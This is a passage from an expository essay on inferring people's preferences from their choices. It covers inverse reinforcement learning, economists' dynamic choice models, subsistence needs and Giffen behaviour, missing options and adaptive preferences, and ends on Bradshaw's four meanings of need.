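| What she does | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Works the first evening | −1 | 4 |
| Works the second evening | −1 | 4 |
| Sits the exam | 10 | 0 |
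| Gives up before starting | 0 | 0 |
| Gives up after one evening | 0 | −5 |
| Gives up after two evenings | 0 | −10 |

Under either reward, she gets 8 in total for sitting the exam, 0 for never starting, −1 for stopping after one evening and −2 for stopping after two. So she will act the same way under both, but under A she dislikes the work and wants the result, while under B she enjoys the work and doesn't care about the exam.

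Suppose the syllabus starts changing every morning, so that an evening's work leaves her no closer to the exam. Under A she gives up at once, while under B she still earns 4 every evening and carries on. An analyst who had picked the wrong reward would have predicted her behaviour perfectly before the change but would get it wrong afterwards.

Observing her in both worlds would resolve the ambiguity. The DDC survey cites a proof by Cao and colleagues that rewards are identifiable, up to a constant, if the observer sees the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. Economists can seldom arrange this, so they usually fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every situation. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) suggests, for example, that an outside option might reasonably get a reward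 of zero.

The survey describes this as "far from innocuous". If the anchor is wrong, the model still fits every observed choice, but its predictions for a new policy may fail. At the pharmacy, a reward of zero for leaving without the medicine is sensible for Nora, because nothing happens to her, but not for Marta, who goes home to a week of illness. Some predictions hold under any anchor, and economists have worked out which kinds.

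### When the person's rationality is unknown too

So far the analyst has assumed that she knows how Marta's rewards lead to her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if the analyst has to infer this link as well. They call it a *planner*, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. It includes all of a person's good sense, habits and biases.

To give the observer every advantage, they assume she already knows the person's whole policy, so further watching would teach her nothing. They then ask which pairs of planner and reward would produce that policy. They prove that every reward function belongs to at least one such pair, because it can be paired with a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward is.

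Suppose, to keep things simple, that Marta takes the medicine every single week. Three of the possible readings are:

| Reading | Her planner | Her reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Takes whatever has the highest reward | 1 for the medicine, 0 for the trip |
| Anti-rational | Takes whatever has the lowest reward | −1 for the medicine, 0 for the trip |
| Indifferent | Takes the medicine whatever the rewards are | 0 for both |

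An assistant that accepted the anti-rational reading would take away Marta's medicine and put her on the coach. Changing the environment separated the student's two rewards, but it can't separate these readings, because each can reproduce what Marta would do in every situation. The assistant has no safe option either, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

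Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them, and argue that it doesn't rescue the inference:

1. A program that outputs a planner and a reward needs only a short extra instruction, "apply one to the other", to output the policy. The policy is therefore barely more complex than the simplest pair that explains it.
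2. Starting from the policy, another short instruction builds each of the three readings. For the fully rational one it is "give 1 to whatever she does, give 0 to everything else, and take the highest".
3. Each of the three is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. A sensible account of a person has to contain more. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers swayed what they would pay for goods, and apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates tastes from biases has to say how strong each such effect is.

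They prove the first three steps for programming languages in which those instructions are short. The fourth is a conjecture, which they support with examples of people disagreeing about what counts as irrational, across cultures and even with themselves.

They also prove that a sensible reading and its exact opposite, with both planner and reward reversed, have similar complexity, since two minus signs turn one into the other. This seems to me the weaker part of the case, because a small difference in complexity can make a large difference in probability. On the usual form of the simplicity rule, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so if the minus signs took 10 bits, the opposite reading would be about 1,000 times less probable. The rule might then rank Marta's tastes above their opposite and still rank the three crude readings above both.

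A blog post on the same argument, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The switch could stand for coercive brain surgery, release from an annoying social duty, or a change in what the machine enjoys, and even the machine's complete program doesn't determine which. One reader replied that a retractable pen also behaves differently when someone presses its button, yet nobody attributes values to the pen. Another suggested that the idea of a reward applies to things that choose by predicting the consequences of their actions. This test is reasonable, and people pass it much of the time, but applying it requires evidence about how someone decides as well as what she does.

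A third reader described a toddler with a cupcake and a cricket in front of him. At first he eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth time he reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. If people learn from experience, the change in his choice shows that he prefers the cupcake.

This inference is persuasive, but it depends on an assumption about the toddler that his behaviour alone does not establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions. Inference is not hopeless, but the theorem means that analysts who report what Marta values should also report what they assumed about her rationality.

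### A behavioural model that is nearly right

No analyst's assumption about how people choose will be exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) noted that the standard behavioural models are wrong in most applications, yet few researchers had studied the consequences, apart from some work on observers who mistake which options a person had. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derived exact conditions under which the error in the inferred reward stays within a chosen limit when behaviour departs from the assumed model. It concluded that a very slightly wrong model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

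The voucher formula shows how this can happen. If Marta takes the medicine 999 times in 1,000, the gap at β = 1 is 6.9. If she takes it 9,999 times in 10,000, the gap is 9.2. A rare slip unrelated to the value of either option, such as ticking the wrong box, can therefore change the estimated gap by a third.

Skalse and Abate then studied people who discount the future *hyperbolically*, so that a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its size. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting fits human choices better than the *exponential* discounting usual in IRL, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. While the person is at home, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her, so joining looks worthwhile. Once she has joined, exercise is immediate and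 the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

What she does depends on whether she foresees this. A "naive" person joins and never exercises. A "sophisticated" one foresees that she would waste the fee and doesn't join. A "resolute" one keeps to her original plan. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting and sees the naive person pay for a membership she never uses must attribute her choice to noise or conclude that she likes owning a membership. The sophisticated person behaves exactly like someone with no interest in fitness.

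Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount in any way other than exponentially, IRL generally cannot learn enough about the reward to work out the best policy, even if we know how they discount. The experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, in which a fitted β worked quite well with biased people, are consistent with this because they measured performance in small tasks with a limited list of candidate rewards, while the theorems cover every reward function compatible with the behaviour.

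### Put the beliefs and biases into the model

If people make systematic mistakes, an analyst can try to infer the mistakes along with the preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) begins with the example of a man who smokes every day, wishes he could quit and regrets each cigarette. A noisy-rationality model, which treats errors as random, predicts his behaviour well but gets his values wrong, because he makes the same "error" every day.

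Their program describes each possible person by her utilities, her beliefs about the world, how steeply she discounts the future, whether she foresees her own temptations, and how noisy her choices are. It then runs the same update as in the voucher example, but over these full descriptions instead of rewards alone.

In one of their cases, a woman takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which goes past a doughnut shop, and ends up in the doughnut shop. Another branch was closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense unless she meant to go to the café and gave in on the way. In another case, a noodle shop on the route is closed, and the program allows for the possibility that the walker may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. This partly answers Hausman's complaint that choices depend on beliefs, because the program infers the beliefs too.

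In another example, a person ate at the doughnut shop on two outings out of three and at the café on the other. A model without temptation would imply that she prefers doughnuts. The program, which allows for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and a higher probability if its starting assumptions made high noise less likely. This slightly favours the opposite of the ordinary conclusion, and shows how much the result depends on those assumptions.

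To check whether such inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain the same walks. The subjects, who had already seen the walker choose the café twice, gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. This is evidence that the program shares people's normative assumptions, but not independent evidence that those assumptions are true, since the walkers were imaginary and had no real preferences.

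### Hard decisions, and people who want to be understood

Some choices are more informative than others. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c for treating and q(1 − c) for not treating, so treating is better when q is greater than c.

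If the doctor treats patients whose risk of a heart attack is 10% or more and sends the others home, she must regard a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If a test showed with certainty which patients were having a heart attack, she would treat them and discharge the rest however she weighed the two mistakes, so an observer would learn nothing about that weighting. The number of decisions an observer needs to see depends on how precise the estimate must be and on how many patients have a risk near the doctor's threshold.

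Laidlaw and Russell show that the method can also work for some doctors who do not decide optimally, such as one who ignores part of the patient's record. The observer may not need to know which part. But she must know how probable a heart attack is given what the doctor saw. If doctors can misjudge the risks, she may be unable to tell a timid doctor from a misinformed one.

All these methods assume that the person goes about her business while a machine watches. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the person and the machine play a game. Both receive the person's reward, but only she knows at the start what it is. The machine therefore does well only if it finds out what she wants, and she has a reason to help it do so.

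This changes what each of them should do. If Marta knows a new household robot is learning from her, she might put the medicine by the door days before she needs it to show that it must never run out, which she would have no reason to do if she lived alone. The robot may do better by asking her or waiting than by acting on a guess, especially when a mistake would be serious. It can also choose what to ask. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people make many errors, asking them to compare two options is more informative than watching them demonstrate a task.

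Cooperation gives the machine better data, but the machine still needs a model of her behaviour. If it assumes that Marta is teaching when she is only tidying, it will mistake the bottle's position for a message. The game also assumes that she knows her own reward function, which is doubtful because she has never had the illness before.

### Joining the economists' methods to IRL

By 2026, economists and computer scientists were using each other's tools for these problems. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Pranjal Rawat and John Rust, describes two fields that developed nearly the same mathematics. One group of economists estimated what Danish drivers want from cars, using choices made when new cars were heavily taxed, and then simulated other taxes. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most people better off, raise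 more revenue and cut emissions. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to infer what travellers want in a route and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%.

A 2026 study of serialised fiction, also described in the survey, combines the two approaches. Readers decide after each chapter whether to continue, and a neural network uses the text as part of the situation they face. The researchers set the reward for quitting to zero, a plausible baseline for someone putting down a novel, so that they could separate the pleasure of the current chapter from the hope of a better one later. According to the survey, a model estimated on one group of readers accurately predicted how another group changed its behaviour in a field experiment. This is much better evidence than a close fit to old data, though it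 supports the model's predictions more directly than any claim about what is good for readers.

Economists have also applied IRL to ordinary shopping. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (2025) introduces PEARL (Preference Extraction and Reward Learning), an algorithm that searches for the utility function that best explains a set of purchases. The analyst chooses the general form of the function in advance, and the paper uses a neural network that can represent, for instance, how the price of one good affects purchases of another. PEARL did better than a benchmark method on artificial data, with and without noise. The paper reports no test on real shoppers, whose preferences may not fit the chosen form.

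Some such restriction is unavoidable. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam, 2012) points out that if an analyst allows every utility function covered by Afriat's theorem, no finite number of purchases is enough, in general, to predict the next one accurately. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* cites a 1978 result that unlimited purchase data would determine a single ranking, provided that the shopper's utility never changes too abruptly from one bundle to the next. Real purchase records are finite, so the inferred utility always depends partly on the form the analyst chooses.

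Beliefs remain the hardest part. Most DDC models, and the newer IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities. Romeo would not fit such a model. Economists who studied professional tennis in 2025 could drop the assumption because they had good reason to take the reward as known, since a server wants to win the game. This let them infer the players' beliefs about where to serve, and they argued that distorted beliefs explained the players' poor choices. In most of life nobody knows the reward beforehand. Rawat and Rust report that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational, or on telling whether such people cannot work out the best action or have the facts wrong.

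## Check for need, poverty and missing options

An analyst who knows exactly what Marta believes and how reliably she reasons could still misread her choices, because she has to secure necessities before she can spend on anything else. Economists encountered a version of this problem well before they had a theory of preference.

### Water and diamonds

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the word "value" has two meanings. *Value in use* is how useful a thing is, and *value in exchange* is the quantity of other goods it will buy. He observed that nothing is more useful than water, but that it buys very little, whereas a diamond has hardly any use and buys a great deal. Karl Marx kept the distinction in *Capital* (1867), where a thing's *use value* is its power to satisfy a human want. He thought it didn't matter whether the want came from the stomach or from fancy, so by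 his definition a diamond has a use value even though nobody needs one.

In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras explained why the two values differ. They argued that a price reflects the usefulness of one more unit of a good, and that each further unit is less useful than the last. The economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk later illustrated this *marginalist* answer with a farmer who has five sacks of grain. The farmer needs the first sack to stay alive and the second to stay healthy. He feeds poultry with the third, makes brandy from the fourth and feeds parrots with the fifth. If he loses a sack, only the parrots go without, so he would swap one for anything he likes more than keeping parrots. Water is cheap because losing a little of it likewise means giving up only its least important use.

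This solves Smith's puzzle about prices, as the marginalists intended. But an observer who watches the farmer trade his fifth sack learns only how much he cares about parrots. If the harvest fails and he has one sack left, he will not sell it at any price, and she could not have predicted that from his earlier trades.

The marginalist answer also leaves out whether the people bidding have enough money. How much someone will pay depends on how much she wants the thing and how easily she can spare the money. Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, quotes the philosopher Henry Shue's complaint that standard economics treats an epicure's wish for more seasoning and a starving child's wish for water as the same kind of thing. On that analysis, the two wishes differ only in how much each person is willing to pay. In a drought, a man who wants to fill his swimming pool may be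 able to outbid a family that has nothing to drink.

### The same tastes at two incomes

Economists can build necessities into a utility function. The best-known way is the *Stone–Geary* model, which Sancho (2024), in *Stone–Geary meets CES*, traces to work by Geary in 1950 and Stone in 1954. Every good has a *subsistence amount*, the quantity a person secures before spending on anything else:

U = Σ bᵢ ln(xᵢ − gᵢ)

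Here xᵢ is the quantity of good i that she consumes, gᵢ is its subsistence amount, and bᵢ is the weight she gives to having more than that. The weights add up to 1. The logarithm rises steeply just above zero, so if she has barely more than the subsistence amount of food, a little extra food is worth more to her than almost anything else.

To find what she buys, compare the last unit of money she spends on each good. Spent on good i, it adds bᵢ / (pᵢ(xᵢ − gᵢ)) to her utility, where pᵢ is the price. If food gave her more for that money than clothes did, she would buy more food and fewer clothes, so at her best bundle the two figures are equal. That happens when her spending above subsistence is in proportion to the weights. The textbook chapter *Demand Systems* gives the resulting rule, in which M stands for her total spending:

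pᵢxᵢ = pᵢgᵢ + bᵢ(M − Σ pₖgₖ)

In words, she first pays for the subsistence amount of everything and then divides what is left according to the weights.

Suppose Marta has an income of 100 a week and her sister has 400. They have the same tastes. Both have a subsistence amount of 80 units for food and zero for everything else, and both give food a weight of 0.2. All prices are 1.

| | Marta | Her sister |
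|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 400 |
| Subsistence food | 80 | 80 |
| Money left over | 20 | 320 |
| Extra food (0.2 of the money left over) | 4 | 64 |
| Total spending on food | 84 | 144 |
| Share of income | 84% | 36% |

An analyst who takes budget shares for values will give food a weight of 0.84 for Marta and 0.36 for her sister, and conclude that Marta cares far more about eating. The analyst is in effect using the *Cobb–Douglas* function, a special case of the Stone–Geary function in which every subsistence amount is zero and budget shares equal the weights. The mistake shows up when Marta's income changes. If she gets another 100 a week, the analyst will expect her to spend 84 of it on food, but she will spend only 20.

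The sisters also differ in what they would pay for other things. In this model, the utility from one more unit of money is 1 divided by the money left over after subsistence, so it is 1/20 for Marta and 1/320 for her sister. If a new medicine would raise the utility of each by the same amount, her sister would pay 16 times as much for it. An auction would show a large difference in how much they value the medicine when the only difference is in their incomes. (This assumes that one can compare utility between people, which many economists would refuse to do.)

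### Recovering the requirement

Identifying the tastes requires data on spending at both incomes. The sister's income is 300 higher than Marta's and her food spending is 60 higher, so the weight is 60/300, or 0.2. Because only food has a subsistence amount, food spending under the rule is 0.8 times that amount plus 0.2 times income. Marta spends 84 on food from an income of 100, so the subsistence amount is (84 − 0.2 × 100)/0.8, or 80.

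This calculation depends on assumptions, most of which the analyst can't check from two receipts. It assumes that the sisters have the same weight and requirement. If Marta carries bricks for a living and her sister sits at a desk, Marta probably needs more food, and the analyst will get both numbers wrong.

The analyst also assumed that nobody has a subsistence amount of anything except food. Suppose instead that the sisters need 82 units of food and 8 units of fuel. Marta then has 10 left over and spends 2 of it on food, which again brings her food spending to 84. Her sister has 310 left over, and her food spending comes to 144. As long as prices stay the same, differences in income reveal the weight but not the subsistence amounts. A change in price can reveal those too, but the analyst would need very precise data, because if food doubled in price, the sister would spend 208 on it under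 the first version of the model and 209.6 under the second.

Even a correct estimate of g may not describe a need. *Demand Systems* calls g "a committed or subsistence quantity", but people can commit themselves to things they may not need. A man who smokes 20 cigarettes a day whether he is rich or poor will have a subsistence quantity of 20 cigarettes. The model can show that he secures them before anything else, but judging whether he would come to serious harm without them requires knowledge of tobacco as well as his spending.

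The model also fails for the people in the greatest need. If Marta's income fell to 70, she could not afford 80 units of food, and the formula would include the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined. The model also covers only a single week, but hunger builds up over several. Only a model of choices over time can represent that.

### Eating less rice because it is cheaper

In the Stone–Geary model, people always buy less food when its price rises. Alfred Marshall doubted that this was true of the very poor. In the 1895 edition of his *Principles of Economics*, he credited the statistician Robert Giffen with the observation that a rise in the price of bread makes poor families so much poorer that they give up meat and eat more bread, which is still the cheapest food they can get.

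In an invented example, a man needs 1,950 calories a day. A bowl of rice has 300 calories, and a portion of meat has 150 and costs 2. He prefers the taste of meat, so he buys as much of it as he can while still getting enough calories. If he can't get enough calories, he buys only rice.

| Daily food budget | When rice costs 2 a bowl | When rice costs 1 a bowl |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 rice, no meat (1,200 calories) | 6 rice, 1 meat (1,950 calories) |
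| 14 | 6 rice, 1 meat (1,950 calories) | 4 rice, 5 meat (1,950 calories) |

With 14 to spend, he eats less rice when it becomes cheaper, because he can now afford to get more of his calories from meat. With only 8, he eats more, because he was going hungry. His choices at either budget pass the weak axiom of revealed preference, so an economist testing them for consistency would find nothing unusual. An analyst who saw only rice sales might suppose he buys rice for its prestige, like Osborne and Rubinstein's consumer who spends everything on the more expensive good.

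For more than a century, nobody had good evidence that real people behave this way. Textbooks used to cite potatoes in the Irish famine, but blight had destroyed much of the crop, so the population as a whole could hardly have eaten more potatoes. In *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption*, Jensen and Miller (2008) tested the idea with an experiment that changed prices.

They studied 1,300 poor urban households in China, half in Hunan province, where the staple is rice, and half in Gansu province, where it is wheat. They randomly assigned households to receive either no subsidy or vouchers worth 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 yuan off each 500 grams of the staple. Rice cost 1.2 yuan per 500 grams on average, so the largest voucher cut its price by a quarter. The vouchers lasted five months in 2006 and covered about twice as much as people normally ate. Before, during and after the subsidy, everyone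 in the household listed what they had eaten the previous day.

The table shows the *price elasticity* of rice in Hunan, the percentage change in how much of it people eat when its price rises by 1%. The standard error measures how far chance might have moved the estimate.

| Share of calories from rice before the subsidy | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All households | 0.24 | 0.14 |
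| 80% or less | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| More than 80% | −0.59 | 0.26 |
| 60–80% | 0.64 | 0.19 |

Households that got at least a fifth of their calories from other foods ate less rice when the vouchers made it cheaper. A 10% price cut reduced the amount they ate by nearly 5%. The poorest households, who lived almost entirely on rice, ate more when the price fell. These opposite responses are not visible in the average for all households.

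Jensen and Miller also found that a 1% rise in the price of rice reduced meat consumption by about 1.1% among households that had been eating at least 50 grams of meat per person. The estimate is imprecise, but Marshall's explanation implies such a drop, and a desire for rice as a status symbol would not obviously produce one.

The result for Hunan held up when the researchers changed the cut-off or the statistical method. The figure for the 60–80% group deserves less weight, because they chose that range partly by looking at where the effect was largest. They also considered whether households had sold their vouchers for cash, which could have had a similar effect. Buyers had to sign each voucher, shopkeepers lost a payment if they broke the rules, and audits found no cheating.

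In Gansu the overall elasticity was −0.35, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Jensen and Miller found a positive value of 1.07 among households that got 40–60% of their calories from wheat flour, but they acknowledged the danger of searching many ranges for a result. They suggested that the difference arose because only about a quarter of the Gansu households ate any meat, so few could cut back on it, and because the vouchers covered flour but not the ready-made noodles and bread that people bought.

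By the standards of revealed preference, a rice subsidy can make poor households better off even when they respond by eating less rice. A household with vouchers could have gone on eating as before and kept the savings, but it chose a tastier diet instead. A government that saw rice consumption fall might therefore be wrong to conclude that poor people don't value rice, or that the subsidy did them no good. Jensen and Miller warn, however, that such subsidies may do little for nutrition in households like these.

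### Reading hunger from the diet

The same experiment shows how an analyst can learn about need from choices. To find the households most likely to respond as Marshall described, Jensen and Miller had to separate those that could not get enough calories from those that could. A fixed calorie threshold would not separate them reliably, because requirements vary with age, sex, size, health and physical work. Neither would income, because a labourer needs more money for food than a clerk.

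The share of a person's calories that comes from a staple such as rice can indicate whether she is getting enough calories. Someone who is short of calories buys whatever supplies the most calories per yuan. In Hunan, a yuan bought 1,399 calories as rice but only 331 as pork. A person therefore gives up about 1,000 calories for every yuan she moves from rice to pork, which she is unlikely to do while she is still desperate for calories. Her choice to buy pork suggests that she has met her calorie requirement, even if the observer doesn't know what it is.

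To choose a threshold, Jensen and Miller calculated the cheapest diet that would supply enough calories and protein for people of different ages, weights and activity levels. The calories required varied widely, but the staple's share of them stayed within 79–86% in Hunan and 78–85% in Gansu. They set the threshold at 80% for rice. When they later estimated elasticities across the full range of diets, the response to price changed sign at almost exactly that point, which supports their choice.

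In later work they proposed the staple's share of calories as a measure of hunger. Researchers can then infer from people's own behaviour when they have had enough. But this works only because the researchers supplied a premise about human bodies, that people who lack calories put them before taste. The measure would count a woman as hungry if she ate little but rice because she liked it or because the shop sold nothing else, and as fed if she bought pork for a wedding while short of food. It also doesn't detect other deficiencies, such as a lack of iron.

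*The Transformation of Hunger* instead infers hunger from how strongly people's calorie consumption responds to their income. It assumes that hungry people spend extra money on more calories, while others spend it on better food or something else. The paper applies this method to an 1888 survey of American and British industrial workers. By conventional measures, these workers were two to four times as wealthy as poor people in developing countries today, but their calorie consumption responded more strongly to income. The paper concludes that the workers were hungrier, the opposite of what ranking the two groups by income would suggest.

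### Options the person never had

The households in Hunan could choose between rice and meat. An observer can make a larger error by assuming options that did not exist. Suppose an analyst sees Marta leave the pharmacy without the medicine, and thinks it equally likely that the medicine is worth 3 more to her than the money it costs or 3 less. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, she would leave without it about 5% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second.

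Each time Marta leaves without buying the medicine, the analyst's odds that she does not want it rise by a factor of 20. They start even and reach 400 to 1 after two visits. But if the bottle costs 40 and she has 30, she would have left whether or not she wanted it. The odds should therefore stay even, and each further visit makes the analyst more confident of the wrong answer.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error systematically. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she doesn't notice the cheaper packet beside it, which has more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Unlike Marta, whose choice set is limited by what she can afford, the shopper has a smaller choice set because she didn't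 notice one of the packets.

A robot can sometimes detect that its list of a person's options is wrong. If it sees her do something that isn't on the list, it can fall back on a safe course of action. The dangerous errors are the ones in which everything she does is on the list, because this check can't detect them.

Freedman and colleagues simulated these errors in four small grid worlds containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best route available to her. A robot inferred her reward function from that route, using its own list of what she could have done, and then planned a route for itself. They measured *regret*, which is how much lower the robot's route scored on the person's true reward function than the route it would have planned with the correct list. They ran 24 simulations for each kind of error.

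| Options the robot credits to the person | Who has the best option on their list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than she had | Both | 0.04 |
| More than she had | Both | −0.04 |
| Some extra, some missing | Both | −0.001 |
| More than she had | Only the robot | 0.23 |
| Some extra, some missing | Only the robot | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong list usually did not change what the robot did. When the person had the best option and took it, the errors did little harm on average. In some runs they helped, because they made the robot more confident of something that happened to be true.

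The worst results came when the robot assumed a better option than any the person really had. In one case, a person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set of options included several shorter routes with less lava that did not exist, and left out the worse route that she had really avoided. It therefore inferred that she preferred lava and longer routes, when she wanted to avoid both. The average regret of 2.06 depends heavily on a few such cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7, so 24 runs give only a very imprecise estimate.

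Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure which options a person had should list too many rather than too few. A longer list is more likely to include the bad alternatives the person rejected, which protects against learning the exact opposite of what she wants. This advice is risky where people are poor, because the argument relies on the person having had at least two options. If Marta could only leave and the designer adds "buy the medicine" to her list, leaving becomes the worst option on it, and the robot learns that she wants to avoid the medicine.

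It is safer to treat the list of options as uncertain. Suppose the analyst at the pharmacy had allowed a 10% chance that Marta could not buy the medicine. After two visits, the odds that she does not want it would be about 9 to 1 instead of 400 to 1. After 100 visits without a purchase, those odds would fall back to almost even, and the analyst would be about 97% sure that she could not buy it. Under noisy rationality, a woman who could buy the medicine but didn't want it would have bought it by mistake about five times in 100 visits, so the lack of any purchase is evidence that Marta could not buy it.

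Freedman and colleagues' results come from toy simulations with no real people, though Skalse and Abate's later theorems about slightly wrong behavioural models suggest a similar conclusion.

### Learning to want less

Missing options can also change what a person wants. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable as his model of an *adaptive preference*, one that has shrunk or shifted to fit poor circumstances. Elster calls a preference adaptive only if the change happened without the person's knowledge, so someone who deliberately trains herself to enjoy a simple life doesn't have one.

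Sen applied the idea to poverty. In Gough's summary, Sen's view is that deprived people lower their desires and reconcile themselves to fate. Gough grants that this helps people bear what they can't change, but he thinks it creates an insurmountable problem for anyone who uses choices to compare the wellbeing of people in different circumstances. If Marta has stopped wanting the medicine after ten years without it, her preferences will make her situation look better than that of someone who lost access last week.

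Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their condition until they learned from a government programme that life could be different. Nussbaum would judge such lives against a list of things every person should be able to do and be, including living in good health. Unlike Elster, who asks how people came to want what they want, she asks what the women lack.

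The philosopher Harriet Baber replied that many supposed adaptive preferences are not adaptive. One of Nussbaum's examples is Jayamma, who carried bricks in Kerala for decades and did not protest that women earned less than men and were never promoted. Baber argued that this does not show that Jayamma preferred low pay. She would have gained nothing by protesting and might have lost her job, so she made a reasonable choice among bad options and would presumably have taken a better one. On this view, analysts who conclude that her preferences were distorted make the robot's mistake of assuming that she rejected an option she never had.

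Baber's reply probably covers a large share of cases, and it avoids treating poor people as bad judges of their own lives. It is less convincing when people turn down a better option that is actually available to them. An observer can sometimes tell these cases apart by adding the missing option and watching what people choose.

| Why Marta never asks for the medicine | When a clinic first offers it free | A year later |
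|---|---|---|
| She has never wanted it | She declines | She still declines |
| She wants it but can't pay | She accepts | She still takes it |
| She has adapted to going without | She may decline | She may have started to take it |

The change in the last row does not prove that Marta's new preference is the authentic one. If her preferences adapted to having no medicine, they may also adapt to having it. Gough points out that the desires of affluent people keep rising without bringing them more satisfaction. He adds that markets shape what people want, so wants cannot be an independent standard for judging markets. An observer therefore needs another reason to prefer Marta's later choices to her earlier ones, such as the harm the illness does.

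Removing adapted preferences from a dataset still requires this judgement, because someone has to decide which ones to remove. Gabriel makes a similar point about AI systems that learn from examples of human conduct. Their designers have to choose whose behaviour to include, and they can't settle that choice by studying more behaviour.

### Signs in the data

Some patterns should prompt an analyst to look for need, poverty or missing options before she reports a preference.

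| Pattern | Possible cause | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The share of income spent on a good falls steeply as income rises | A subsistence amount | How much the same people buy at other incomes and prices |
| People consume more of a staple when its price rises, and less of something they like better | Poverty close to subsistence | How much of their diet the staple supplies |
| A price change seems to have no effect on average | Groups responding in opposite directions | The response at each level of poverty |
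| Nobody ever takes the alternative, even by mistake | The alternative was not available | Stock, opening hours, distance and eligibility |
| Purchases jump on payday | A shortage of cash | How much money people had on the other days |
| The inferred reward favours something that people normally avoid | Options that the analyst imagined | What the people themselves thought they could do |
| People take up a free service slowly | Adaptation, distrust or not knowing about it | Their reasons for declining it at first |

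None of these patterns proves that a need is present. The share of income spent on food falls as income rises in almost every country, even among people who have never been hungry. Purchases may jump on payday because people like to celebrate. Records of service use, such as hospital visits, don't prove need either, because they can reflect distance and cost as well as illness.

The most reliable check is to change one constraint and hold the others fixed, as Jensen and Miller did with their vouchers. Where that is impossible, the analyst can ask people what else they could have done. Sen pointed out that a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat the same amount, so a food diary would not distinguish them. The analyst could tell them apart by asking whether there was food in the house.

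## Check whether recorded use stands in for need

Hospitals, benefit offices and websites usually don't ask people what else they could have done. They learn from records of use instead.

People visit a clinic when they are ill or worried, know that it exists, can get there, can pay and find an available appointment. The doctor then decides which tests to order. All of these affect recorded use, as do the patient's habits and the insurer's listed prices.

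Suppose 100 people in each of two districts have Marta's illness. The northern clinic is on a bus route, so 80 of them attend, along with 20 healthy people who go every year out of habit. The southern clinic opens two mornings a week, and only 25 ill people get an appointment. If the health authority shares out 1,000 doses in proportion to attendance, it will send 800 to the north and 200 to the south, although the need is equal. Southern patients who hear that the clinic has run out of doses may stay at home, which would make the split look right in next year's records.

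### Four meanings of need

In *A taxonomy of social need*, Bradshaw (1972) pointed out that economists' measure of demand is no guide for public services that don't charge. He found that administrators and researchers were instead using four different definitions of need, often without making clear which they meant. His example was a council deciding how many homes to provide for older people.

| Kind of need | Who counts as being in need | How the council could measure it | What can go wrong |
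|---|---|---|---|
| Normative | Anyone below a standard set by experts | Count overcrowded homes and homes without basic amenities | Experts disagree, and may apply middle-class norms to working-class lives |
| Felt | Anyone who wants the service | Ask people whether they would like to move | People may not know what is available, or may not want to admit they need help |
| Expressed | Anyone who asks for it | Count the names on the waiting list | Some people on the list have since found a home, and the rules keep others off it |
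| Comparative | Anyone who resembles the people already receiving it | Look for people similar to existing tenants | The council may have chosen the wrong tenants, or too few |

Felt need is a kind of preference. Expressed need is close to demand, except that people may have to queue instead of pay. Only the normative definition can identify what someone must have to avoid serious harm, and only if the experts set their standard for that purpose.

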